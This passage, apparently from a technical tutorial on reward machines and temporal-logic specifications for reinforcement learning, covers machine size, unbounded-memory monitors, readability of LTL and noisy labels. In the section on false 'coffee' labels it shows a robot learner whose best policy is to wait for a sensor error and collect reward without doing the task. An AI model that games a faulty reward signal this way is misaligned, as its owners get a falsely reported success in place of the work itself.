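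### The coffee task

For F_λ(c ∧ F_λ o) ∧ G_λ ¬d at λ = 0.99, the machine for the delivery part needs only three states after merging. It gives no reward before the coffee or between coffee and delivery, then 0.01 at every step from the delivery on. The machine for the safety part gives 0.01 at every step until something breaks. The combined machine's total reward is the smaller of the two totals.

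If the robot has neither delivered nor broken anything after n steps, the safety half has scored 1 − λⁿ and the delivery half 0, so the gap is λ⁻ⁿ − 1, which depends only on the number of steps. The gap reaches 1 at step 69, when λⁿ falls below one half, and the machine then drops the safety half. After that, the robot can break things on its way to the office without losing any reward. This matches the formula, because a delivery that late scores less than 0.5 and the safety half has already scored more than that.

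If the robot delivers at step 20, the gap is then about 0.22. Both halves now earn 0.01 per step, so the gap grows by a factor of 1/0.99 each step. It reaches 1 at step 170, and from that step on, a first breakage no longer lowers the formula's score.

The handwritten machine for the coffee task had four states. This one also has to distinguish most of the first 69 steps and, after an early delivery, track the gap for many more steps.

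### Machine size as λ nears 1

Alur and colleagues prove that the machine is finite, but they don't bound its size. The construction can store a great deal that turns out to be irrelevant. In p ∨ X q, suppose that p is true at the start and q at the next step. The gap begins at (1 − λ)/λ and grows by a factor of 1/λ per step, so it needs about

log(λ/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

further steps to reach 1. At λ = 2/3 that means two steps. At λ = 0.99 it means about 457, and the unreduced machine has a separate state for each of them. None of these states is needed. The score was settled as soon as p was true, and the four-state machine works for every λ, with only the size of its payments changing. The machine for p U_λ q is similarly wasteful, since at λ = 0.99 its set I can contain 68 copies of p's machine at once, all of them certain to go on earning the maximum.

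Merging equivalent states removes this waste, but some formulas really do need a large machine. Alur and colleagues give the example G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which asks for p to last and also to end. If p first fails at step k, the score is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ, the same compromise as with the fragile object in the office doorway. An agent that can either stay in a state where p is true or leave for one where p is false forever should therefore make p fail at about

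k = log 0.5 / log λ.

| λ | Steps for which p ∨ X q follows one gap, before merging | Steps to count for G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 457 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 6,903 | 693 |

No construction can avoid the counts in the last column. While the agent waits, the environment's state and the label stay the same, so the agent can use only the reward machine's state to decide when to leave. The product has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each combined state, and at λ = 0.99 an optimal policy has to stay 68 times and then leave. The machine must therefore pass through 69 different states.

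Boker and Henzinger give a criterion that distinguishes the two formulas. They call a gap recoverable if some continuation makes the trailing run the best one, and they show that, under suitable conditions, different recoverable gaps require different states. In p ∨ X q, nothing that happens after p can raise the value of X q to that of p, so the gaps can be merged. In G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, either half can still end up with the smaller value while the gap is below 1, and the size of the gap determines how much reward the machine still has to give.

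The machine's size also depends on when it gives rewards. For G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p at λ = 0.99, a machine can count the steps up to 69 and give the entire reward when p first fails, at step k. The reward is λ⁻ᵏ − 1 if k is below 69 and 1 otherwise, so its discounted value is 1 − λᵏ in the first case and λᵏ in the second. This takes 71 states.

The standard construction spreads its rewards out so that other operators can build on the result. If p fails early, it gives 0.01 per step until the total is right, and it has to follow a different sequence of gaps for each k. Starting from two-state machines for the two halves, the construction produces more than 10,000 states, and merging equivalent ones removes only about half. At λ = 0.999, the counting machine has about ten times as many states as before, and the standard one has about a hundred times as many.

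The number of machine states affects training even with CRM, because CRM creates one experience per state after every real step. At λ = 0.99, the standard machine would require several thousand updates each time the robot moves.

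## When the monitor needs unbounded memory

A reward machine for a uniformly discounted formula may have thousands of states, but their number is fixed before training starts. For some tasks no fixed number of states is enough, because the monitor has to store a count, a time or a difference that can take infinitely many values. A small change to a specification, such as giving two operators in the same formula different discount factors, can cause this.

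### Two factors in one formula

Suppose a robot queues for a charger, which becomes free with some fixed probability at each step. The robot can then charge for as long as it likes before it leaves for the office, where it stays. Its task is

F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charging ∧ F_λ₂ office,

with λ₁ smaller than λ₂. The first half favours a long charge that starts early, and the second half favours an early arrival at the office. Alur and colleagues use an MDP of this form to prove that a discounted LTL formula may have no optimal finite-memory policy.

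If the robot waits for k steps and then charges for m steps, its score is the smaller of λ₁ᵏ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) and λ₂ᵏ⁺ᵐ. Charging for longer raises the first number and lowers the second, so the best m is within a step of the point where they are equal:

m = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)ᵏ) / log(1/λ₂).

The table gives this value for λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9.

| Steps spent waiting | Best charging time | Score |
|---|---|---|
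| 0 | 6.6 steps | 0.5 |
| 10 | 13.7 steps | 0.08 |
| 50 | 55.9 steps | 0.00001 |

Each step in the queue multiplies the charging half by 0.8 and the office half by 0.9. After a long wait, the charging half is much smaller than the office half, so the robot does best by charging longer to raise it. Each further step in the queue then adds about 1.1 steps to the best charging time.

A policy with N memory states can reach the charger in at most N of them, so it has at most N plans for how long to charge. The best charging time grows without limit as the wait gets longer, so for some waits the policy has no suitable plan. Every length of wait has a positive probability, so the policy's expected score is strictly below the best possible. If λ₁ and λ₂ were equal, the ratio (λ₂/λ₁)ᵏ would always be 1 and the robot could ignore how long it had waited.

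A formula with two different discount factors avoids this problem if its only temporal operators are "next", because it then depends on a fixed number of labels.

Even in the charging example, the unbounded counter improves the score very little. A run that waits for k steps can score at most 0.8ᵏ, so a robot that counts its wait only up to 21 steps loses less than 0.01. Alur and colleagues note that for any ε > 0, some finite-memory policy scores within ε of the best score, because events after some step T hardly affect the result. Computing an exactly optimal policy was still an open problem in 2023.

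### Comparing two running totals

A monitor can also need unbounded memory with a single discount factor. Suppose a robot delivers coffee on two floors, a and b, and its owner doesn't want it to neglect either. The owner gives each delivery a reward of 1 − λ, adds up the discounted rewards for each floor, and scores the run by the smaller total. One machine state is enough to compute either total alone, but to compute the smaller one, a machine also has to store the gap ζ between them.

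With λ = 2/3, each delivery gives a reward of 1/3. A delivery on floor a changes the gap from ζ to (ζ + 1/3)/(2/3), and a delivery on floor b changes it to (ζ − 1/3)/(2/3).

| Delivery | Gap afterwards | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| b | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| b | −0.125 | −1/8 |
| a | 0.3125 | 5/16 |
| b | −0.03125 | −1/32 |

In this sequence, every delivery after the first goes to the floor that is behind. If the robot continues in this way, the gap always stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so either floor can still end up with the smaller total. The gap also never repeats. After n deliveries it is an odd number k divided by 2ⁿ, and the next delivery turns it into

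(3k ± 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

The new numerator is also odd, because 3k is odd and 2ⁿ is even. The fraction therefore never simplifies, and its denominator doubles every time. At λ = 0.99 the same thing happens with powers of 99.

Each of these gaps needs its own machine state. Suppose floor a leads by ζ after n steps. If the robot makes no more deliveries, the smaller total does not change. If it delivers on floor b at every step from then on, the smaller total rises until it equals floor a's, an increase of ζλⁿ. A machine's future rewards depend only on its present state and the labels to come. So if two histories with different positive gaps led to the same state, the difference in score between these two futures, divided by λⁿ, would be the same after both histories. But the result of that division is ζ, which differs between them. A similar argument covers negative gaps, so no finite reward machine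 with γ = 2/3 can compute this score.

The nondeterministic automata of Boker and Henzinger can express this score by guessing at the start which floor to count. A learner needs a definite reward at each step, so it needs a deterministic version of the automaton. A finite one always exists if λ is 1/n for some whole number n and every state has a transition for every label. For every other rational λ, there is some automaton with no finite deterministic version.

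With λ = 1/n, each update multiplies the gap by a whole number. If all rewards are multiples of 1/d, all gaps are too, and only finitely many of those multiples are small enough for the trailing run to catch up. For the two floors at λ = 1/2, the first delivery earns a reward of 1/2 and makes the gap 1. The other floor can no longer overtake, so the owner's score from then on depends only on the floor that is behind.

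The largest factor of this form is 1/2, which reduces a reward ten steps away to less than a thousandth of its value. Learners normally use factors between 1/2 and 1, for which a finite deterministic version may not exist.

Uniformly discounted LTL avoids the problem because its machines give the same reward at every step of a loop, so the lead cannot keep changing. The machine that counts deliveries on floor a gives a reward on only some steps of its loop. Every uniformly discounted formula with λ = 2/3 has a finite machine, so none of these formulas can express the owner's score.

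### Rounding the gaps

An owner who insists on this score can accept a small error. Boker and Henzinger round each gap to a multiple of some fixed width. Rounding at step n changes the result by at most half this width times λⁿ. This limit shrinks with each step, so the total error stays bounded.

For the two floors at λ = 0.99, a width of 0.0002 keeps the error below 0.01 and leaves about 10,000 possible gaps. With three possible labels (a delivery on a, a delivery on b, or neither), storing complete histories of 459 steps, as the PAC algorithm for discounted LTL does, would take about 10²¹⁹ states. In general, the number of states needed to store the histories is doubly exponential in the number of bits that describe how close λ is to 1. Rounding reduces this to a single exponential, and Boker and Henzinger prove that no construction can do better.

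Rounding relies on the far future having little effect, which fails for automata whose runs can get stuck. Suppose a robot receives no penalty for idling unless an inspector appears, at which point it receives a penalty of 1 for every idle step so far, discounted to the time of that step. One run of the automaton adds no penalty but cannot continue when the inspector appears, and another adds 1 per step. At λ = 1/2, the total penalty for a long idle period is 0 without an inspector and nearly 2 with one, however late the inspector appears. A finite reward machine cannot reproduce this jump, because its totals for two traces that agree for n steps can differ by at most a constant times λⁿ.

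No discount factor guarantees that an automaton of this kind has a finite deterministic version, but some automata do have one. *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (Almagor and Dafni, 2023) shows that a program can decide which ones do when λ has the form 1/n. The answer can depend on λ. In the paper's example, an automaton that seeks the lowest discounted total reads a series of a's and can either add 2 at each step or add 3 once and nothing afterwards. The second choice leaves it unable to read a later b. At λ = 1/3, adding 2 forever gives a total of at most 3, so a deterministic automaton can always do that. At λ = 1/2 the total can approach 4, and the better choice depends on whether a b will come. Whether a program can decide this for factors of any other form is an open question, and Almagor and Dafni expect little progress without breakthroughs in number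 theory.

In *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, Boker and Hefetz (2025) study automata that can have a different discount factor, of the form 1/n, on each transition. If a designer may assign these factors freely, some automata again have no finite deterministic version. But an automaton always has one if the labels read so far determine the factor. For example, each label could have its own factor, or the factor could change with the time elapsed. All runs on a trace are then discounted in the same way, so a single gap is still enough to compare two of them.

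The charging formula does not meet this condition because its two halves use different discount factors at the same step. The theorem also concerns automata that score traces, so it does not provide a way to compute an optimal policy for a formula with several discount factors.

### Deadlines in real time

A monitor may also have to store times. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes time-varying measurements with inequalities such as "the position is at least 3" instead of true-or-false labels. Its operators have time intervals, so F_[0,1] means "within 1 time unit".

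If observations arrive at fixed steps, a finite machine can count the steps to a deadline. If events can happen at any real-valued time, the monitor may need unbounded memory. Suppose a robot must press a button exactly one second after every flash of a light. If the light flashes ten times within a second, the monitor has to store ten different times, and there is no limit on how many flashes could fit into that second.

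*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* handles this with a growing list. It translates the formula into an automaton that can split into copies, all of which must succeed. When a new deadline begins, the machine adds an entry to the list with a clock that starts at 0. The agent observes the list as part of its state, which makes the reward Markovian. As with Büchi automata, the agent makes any guesses the automaton requires by taking extra actions.

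A worked example requires a robot to reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, from some point on, to return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The machine counts positions near the boundary as partly inside. It starts with a total weight of 1, which it divides among the possible situations. It splits the weight that counts as having left in half, keeping one half on the general rule and assigning the other to the robot's pending return. The reward is 0.1 times the weight that is either on the general rule or counts as having returned in time.

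| Observed position | Following the rule | Waiting for a return | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1 the machine counts the robot as 60% inside. The remaining 0.4 splits, which creates a second entry with weight 0.2. Position 5.0 is exactly on the boundary and creates a third entry. By the last observation, the second entry's clock has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 weight still in that entry is past its deadline and can no longer earn reward.

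### What the cap does to the guarantee

A program cannot store an endless list, so the method limits it to N entries. When the list is full, the machine discards any new entry together with its weight, which has the same effect as a failed deadline.

With the list capped, a policy whose expected return is exactly 1 still satisfies the formula with probability 1, because any discarded entry would have reduced the return. The converse is false, since a policy may meet every deadline and still lose reward because it has too many open at once. A learner may therefore avoid good behaviour that overflows the list.

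A return of 1 is impossible in many tasks. A robot that first has to travel somewhere earns nothing on the way, and because of discounting, later rewards cannot make up for this. This is true of both tasks in the experiments.

Returns below 1 are hard to interpret. Suppose the robot must correct every departure from a region within 1 second, and its observations come 1.5 seconds apart. In every run, the robot is clearly outside the region at one observation and clearly inside at all the others. It misses a deadline each time, so the satisfaction probability is 0. But only half of the weight fails, and the other half keeps earning reward, so the return is at least 0.5. A designer would have to measure the satisfaction rate separately.

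The experiments use five simulated control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robotic hand. The agent has to bring a position above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also requires it to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either target region. The list could hold 50 entries. One kind of baseline received the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements, and the other used a recurrent neural network with its own learned memory.

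On the easier task, agents with the new machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the baselines in every environment except one with a robot arm, where the baselines were competitive. The deadline made the baselines much worse, while agents with the new machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. Replacing the partial weights near boundaries with a strict distinction between inside and outside made little difference to the satisfaction rate, but the partial weights generally led to larger safety margins.

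These results do not isolate the benefit of the list, because the baselines also learned from a different reward, a running measure of how strongly the trace satisfied the formula. The tasks also did not require unbounded memory. With fixed time steps and a strict distinction between inside and outside, returning to the centre meets all open deadlines at once, so only the oldest one matters, and a counter from 0 to 30 can track it. The theoretical construction uses two discount factors, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme for tasks that never end, but the experiments used 0.99 throughout.

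In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé avoid the growing list by keeping the reward machine finite and using STL formulas as its labels. A label might be "the car has kept a safe distance for the last two seconds". A separate program checks the formula over a sliding window, and the machine reads only the result. They recommend formulas with short time horizons, which need short windows.

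The label now depends on recent history, so the environment's state and the machine's state together may not determine the next reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest adding to the agent's observations a number that measures how strongly the window satisfies the formula. This helps, but the number doesn't capture everything in the window. For example, if the number is the smallest distance over the last two seconds, then when that distance drops out of the window, the next value may depend on the second-smallest distance.

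### Registers

A monitor can also store real numbers in registers, which are memory cells that it updates at every step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses them for a version of LTLf in which each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. For example, "in the office" might have the value 1 in the office and 0.5 in the hall. "And" takes the smaller of two values, F takes the largest value over the trace, and G takes the smallest. Unlike values in discounted LTL, these values do not depend on how long something takes.

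For F o, one register holds the largest value of o so far, and the monitor outputs that value as the reward at every step. A robot therefore gets a larger reward as soon as it is closer to the office than it has been before, while an ordinary LTLf machine gives no reward until it arrives. A designer can combine several formulas in a weighted sum, and violating a safety formula replaces the whole reward with a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run. Because the registers hold nearly all the information about the past, the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, while the number of DFA states can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case.

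However, the states of Adalat and Belardinelli's product MDP are pairs of an environment state and a monitor state, which leave out the registers, although the reward comes from a register. Suppose two robots are in the hall at the same step, and only one has been in the office earlier. If both stay in the hall, the one that visited the office earns 1 and the other earns 0.5, even though they have the same pair, action and next pair. The reward is therefore not Markovian in this product, but the proof of their theorem that a policy on these pairs is enough assumes that it is.

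The monitor states cannot supply the missing information, because they change the same way whatever the labels are. Suppose that in the corridor with the coffee machine, each attempt to move left from the hall fails half the time. After two steps, the robot may be back in the hall with coffee, or it may have failed twice and have no coffee. It should turn right in the first case and left in the second, but the monitor is in the same state in both.

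Adding the registers to the product state solves this. If the environment has finitely many states, the memory stays finite, because taking maxima, minima and differences from 1 produces only finitely many values from finitely many label values. A learner can then still use a table, although perhaps a very large one. In continuous environments the registers can take infinitely many values, and a neural network would need them as extra inputs.

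The printed update rules also get the order of events wrong. For F(c ∧ F o), they keep the largest value of o so far, take the smaller of that and the current value of c, and store the largest result. With true-or-false labels, a robot that fetches coffee and then enters the office gets 0, because it has not yet been in the office when it reaches the coffee machine, and c is 0 in the office. A robot that visits the office and then the coffee machine gets 1. The inner F o should refer to steps after the coffee, but its register covers the steps before.

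The monitor for this formula is easy to fix with two registers. The first stores the largest value of c so far. At each step, the monitor takes the smaller of that value and the current value of o as the degree to which the robot has now completed the task. The second register stores the largest result so far.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested their monitors in 12 environments, using Q-learning with tables for the grids and PPO, a neural-network method, for continuous control. They compared them with handwritten rewards and with Boolean monitors, whose formulas are only true or false. The measure was the degree of task completion at the end of each episode, averaged over training. Six of the environments show the range of results:

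| Environment | Handwritten reward | Boolean monitor | Monitor with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The monitors with registers did better than the Boolean ones in 11 environments, though by less than one percentage point in two of them. They did worse in Frozen Lake, contrary to Adalat and Belardinelli's claim that their monitors consistently match or outperform Boolean ones. The researchers explain that in small grids a measure of distance can lead an agent towards obstacles. The handwritten reward usually did better than both kinds of monitor.

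The registers explain only part of the large difference in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height. The specification with registers also rewarded upward speed and gave the goal five times the weight it had in the Boolean version. Neither this specification nor the one for Cartpole contains ordered subtasks, so the problem with F(c ∧ F o) does not affect either result.

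### Counters, stacks and stored values

Matching deliveries to requests requires a counter that adds one for each request and subtracts one for each delivery. Adalat and Belardinelli mention counting automata as one extension of reward machines. The pushdown reward machines introduced in 2025 use a stack, which can also record order. A robot that piles up boxes and must unload them from the top needs a stack to deliver the last box first.

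A more general approach uses the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a language for checking the behaviour of running programs. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build reward machines whose state is the part of the specification that the agent still has to satisfy. This remainder can contain values from earlier events. For example, a specification may require that whenever a robot moves north, it next moves south by the same distance. After the robot moves 3 units north, the remainder is "move south by 3". The distance can be any number, so there can be infinitely many remainders.

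An earlier system, RMLGym, used the same kind of monitor but did not show its state to the agent, so the same action in the same place could bring different rewards for no reason the agent could observe. Donnelly and colleagues add the remainder to the agent's state, which corresponds to what Adalat and Belardinelli's product lacks. They report that agents learn history-dependent tasks more effectively this way than with RMLGym. Their version also adds rewards for intermediate progress, which may explain part of the improvement.

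With a visible counter, the reward is Markovian, but the product has infinitely many states, too many for a table of values. Discounting bounds the return lost by capping the counter. Suppose at most one request arrives per step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. Rewards after step 459 contribute less than 1% of the largest possible return, and the counter cannot exceed 459 before then. If the machine counts up to 459 and gives no reward after an overflow, its optimal policy therefore loses at most 1% of that return. At γ = 0.9999, the same guarantee would require a cap of about 46,000, and a learner with a separate table entry for each count would rarely visit most of them.

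## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A correct compilation of F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d guarantees that the reward matches the formula, but the formula may not match what the robot's owner wants, and the labels may not match what happens in the building. Errors can enter when a person writes or reads the formula, when a sensor produces the labels, when a language model writes the machine, and when the designer chooses the rewards and the discount.

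### How well people read temporal logic

Researchers often recommend temporal logic, claiming that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it. A specification was valid if every plan that met it would win. On average participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about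 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were more often right than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A designer who reads the coffee formula and pictures a robot bringing coffee makes the same mistake. It is more useful to picture a robot that satisfies the formula but does something unwelcome.

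Translating the symbols into English, or arranging them as a decision tree, made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers. The task was new to everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trained reviewer would do.

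In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested reading and writing LTL separately. They asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL.

| Group | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year | 24% | 47% |

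These rates probably overstate how often people get an average formula wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many errors among 90 earlier students. But the formulas were short, and the researchers tested worked mostly in formal methods or AI.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the coffee task, this gives F(c ∧ F o) ∧ ¬d, which forbids breaking things only at the first step. A common error in reading formulas was forgetting that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 overlooked this in at least one answer.

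Some students mistakenly wrote G red U ¬red for a light that stays red until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true if the light is off at the first step, since "until" then requires nothing of earlier steps. Software can catch such errors by listing the shortest traces that satisfy a formula. Five later surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, also covered LTLf and again found mistakes among experts.

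A good interface seems to help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a tool to build LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour, and they understood the results well, though some had trouble with constraints. People may also be better at showing what they want than at writing it down. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants mostly disagreed that the specification they had written captured their intention, but mostly agreed that one inferred from their demonstrations did.

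### Asking about traces instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs next to a specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a similar method in which users see no formulas and only say whether a given trace is acceptable.

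1. The user labels a few initial traces as acceptable or not.
2. The program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that agrees with those labels, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and constructs a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other. If no such trace exists, they are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. The user labels the new trace, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer.
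5. When no rival is left, it moves on to larger formulas, up to a set limit.

For the coffee task, the program might compare F(c ∧ F o) with the looser F c ∧ F o. The trace {o}, {c}, in which the robot visits the office before the coffee machine, satisfies only the looser formula. An owner can reject this trace without knowing temporal logic. Another pair of candidates might forbid breakages forever or only until the delivery. They disagree on the trace {c}, {o}, {d}, in which the robot breaks something after the delivery. The owner must then decide whether to allow this, and the handwritten and compiled machines differ on the same question.

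The program can also prompt the user to explain in ordinary language what is wrong with a trace. In an example from Roy and Huang, a robot must make a delivery after each pickup before picking up again. A hint that a delivery must come after a pickup reduced the number of labelled traces from 20 to 16.

They tested the method on 36 formulas based on patterns used in practice. It identified all of them when it compared every candidate, even when there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a particular environment. Restricting the traces reduces the number of questions because two formulas may differ only on traces that can never occur in that environment. The result then holds for that environment, but the same formula may be wrong in another.

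The teacher in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly. A person may make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula, because the method deletes every formula that disagrees with an answer. The owner can check for this by labelling some new traces at the end and comparing the labels with the final formula. Labelling traces as acceptable or not also doesn't show how much a delay matters, so the method can't help to choose γ or λ.

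### One false "coffee"

Suppose the formula is right and the robot walks from the hall to the office without coffee, but its sensor wrongly reports coffee at step 1.

| Step | Robot's position | Label | Correct machine state | Actual machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hall | ∅ | u₀ | u₀ |
| 1 | hall | {c}, false | u₀ | u₁ |
| 2 | hall | ∅ | u₀ | u₁ |
| 3 | office | {o} | u₀ | done, reward 1 |

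The handwritten machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀, so a single false "coffee" label puts it in the wrong state for the rest of the run. The trace is then identical to that of a robot that really fetched the coffee, so a monitor that reads only labels can't distinguish the two runs. A missed "coffee" does less harm because the robot can return to the coffee machine and try again, but a false d ends the run as a failure.

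Errors add up over a run. A sensor that falsely reports coffee in 1% of steps does so at least once in 18% of 20-step runs.

A learner may even rely on the errors. Suppose the robot is standing outside the office, the trip for coffee takes 20 steps, and the sensor has an independent 10% chance of giving a false report at each step. At γ = 0.99, fetching the coffee earns 0.82. Waiting for a false report and then stepping into the office earns 0.90 on average, so the best policy for this reward is to wait. Waiting is better than the trip whenever the rate of false reports exceeds about 5%.

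### Keeping track of the doubt

Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable when it reports something rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot visited every cell once, the sensor would on average report coffee 1.98 times at the machines and 1.06 times elsewhere, so the probability that a report of coffee is true is only 0.65.

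Prob-IRM, the method in this paper, keeps a probability for each machine state, so after this report u₁ has probability 0.65 and u₀ has about 0.35. The policy receives these probabilities as input. The reward is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine from noisy traces, but it assumes the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is judging.

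In the main experiments, the sensor for the first event in each task was noisy. When 90% of its reports were true, Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten reward machine. At 80%, it did worse on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. An older method that assumes every label is correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it. In a separate test at 80%, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. These settings are less noisy than they sound, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells, the sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its reports to be true.

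Small probabilities of error also accumulate. With the 99% sensor, each "no coffee" reading leaves a probability of about 0.0002 that there was coffee. Over an episode of 500 steps, about 9% of the probability can move from u₀ to u₁ even if the sensor never reports coffee. A machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one, because less probability moved wrongly into the accepting state and fewer episodes ended too early.

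*RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model to label images and also keeps probabilities over machine states. It adds knowledge about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. In a simulated task where a robot had to close and lock a drawer and a window, the agent succeeded 53% of the time with this method, 16% when it treated the model's labels as correct, and 97% when it had true labels. Very low error rates can matter too. Flipping 2% of the labels in a simple grid world reduced success on a task with six objects and ordering rules from 99% to 55% when the agent treated the labels as correct, and from 98% to 79% when it kept probabilities.

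Before any training, a designer can check the labels by labelling a sample of steps by hand and counting the false positives and false negatives for each proposition. Rare errors need large samples. If 3,000 steps without coffee produce no false report of coffee, the rate of false reports is probably below one in 1,000. A rate near that limit would still cause an error in about 2% of 20-step runs.

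### Doing without a labelling function

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the labelling function and puts conditions on the observation into the machine. In an office grid of 15 by 11 cells, a transition might require x = 3 and y = 6 instead of the label c. The example task gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching one office, then another, and then the starting position. According to the paper, agents with these machines did better than ordinary reinforcement-learning agents and matched agents with labelled reward machines.

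The conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so a solver can check that no two transitions from the same state conflict and that every observation has a transition. The solver can't check whether the coffee machine is actually at x = 3, y = 6. The approach works best when the observation consists of a few meaningful numbers. It would be hard to write a linear inequality over the pixels of a camera image that is true exactly when the robot holds coffee.

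Other methods learn the labels along with the machine. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a neural network on raw observations and rewards. Their method generally did better than recurrent networks, although the experiments assume that the designer knows the true number of symbols (five). *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* needs no rewards, only the behaviour of an agent that already does the task optimally. To guarantee a machine that explains this behaviour, the method may need trajectories as long as the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of machine states. For 108 cells and four machine states, that is 1,728 steps.

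Both methods need something that already reflects the intention, either a correct reward signal or an expert's behaviour. They are more useful for recovering a specification that exists in some other form than for checking whether a new one is right.

### Machines written by language models

A designer can also describe the task in a sentence and let a language model write the machine. *RM-VLM* tested this on 12 tasks, such as "Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order", with ten attempts at each. The model first chose the propositions and then wrote the machine. An attempt counted as correct only if its machine was equivalent to one written by experts on every trace.

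The model wrote a correct reward machine in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can usually detect. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 machines were correct, which they say is consistent with earlier work, including a 2025 system called ARM-FM. ARM-FM also uses language models to write reward machines, but its labelling function is code based on the environment's source code, so it needs access to that source code.

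These are good results for clearly worded tasks, but they don't show what happens with a request like "bring me a coffee and be careful", where the difficulty is deciding what the sentence means. The agents in the paper also trained with the experts' machines, not the generated ones, so their success rates are not evidence about the generated machines.

A designer who needs a model in practice has no expert machine to compare its output with, and reading the output is a weak substitute. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged whether logical conditions correctly described what a function does. As the title indicates, their judgments were poor and overconfident.

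It may work better to have the model write several machines from differently worded descriptions, then have a program search for traces on which they disagree. This search is easy for finite machines, and the owner can then judge the traces it finds. However, it will not reveal a misunderstanding that all the machines share.

### Ranking a few traces

The remaining source of error is the choice of rewards and discount. A designer can test this choice without a robot by running the reward machine on traces written by hand.

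1. Write down a few good, bad and borderline traces, with step numbers.
2. Rank them by intention, before calculating anything.
3. Compute each trace's score under the chosen rewards and discount.
4. Look for reversals, where a worse trace scores higher, and for unintended ties.

Four traces are enough to find problems in the coffee task:

- Good: the robot fetches coffee at step 5, delivers it at step 20 and never breaks anything.
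- Slow: it fetches coffee at step 5 but delivers it only at step 100, and never breaks anything.
- Idle: it stands still forever.
- Careless: it fetches coffee at step 5, delivers it at step 10 and breaks a vase at step 60 on its way out.

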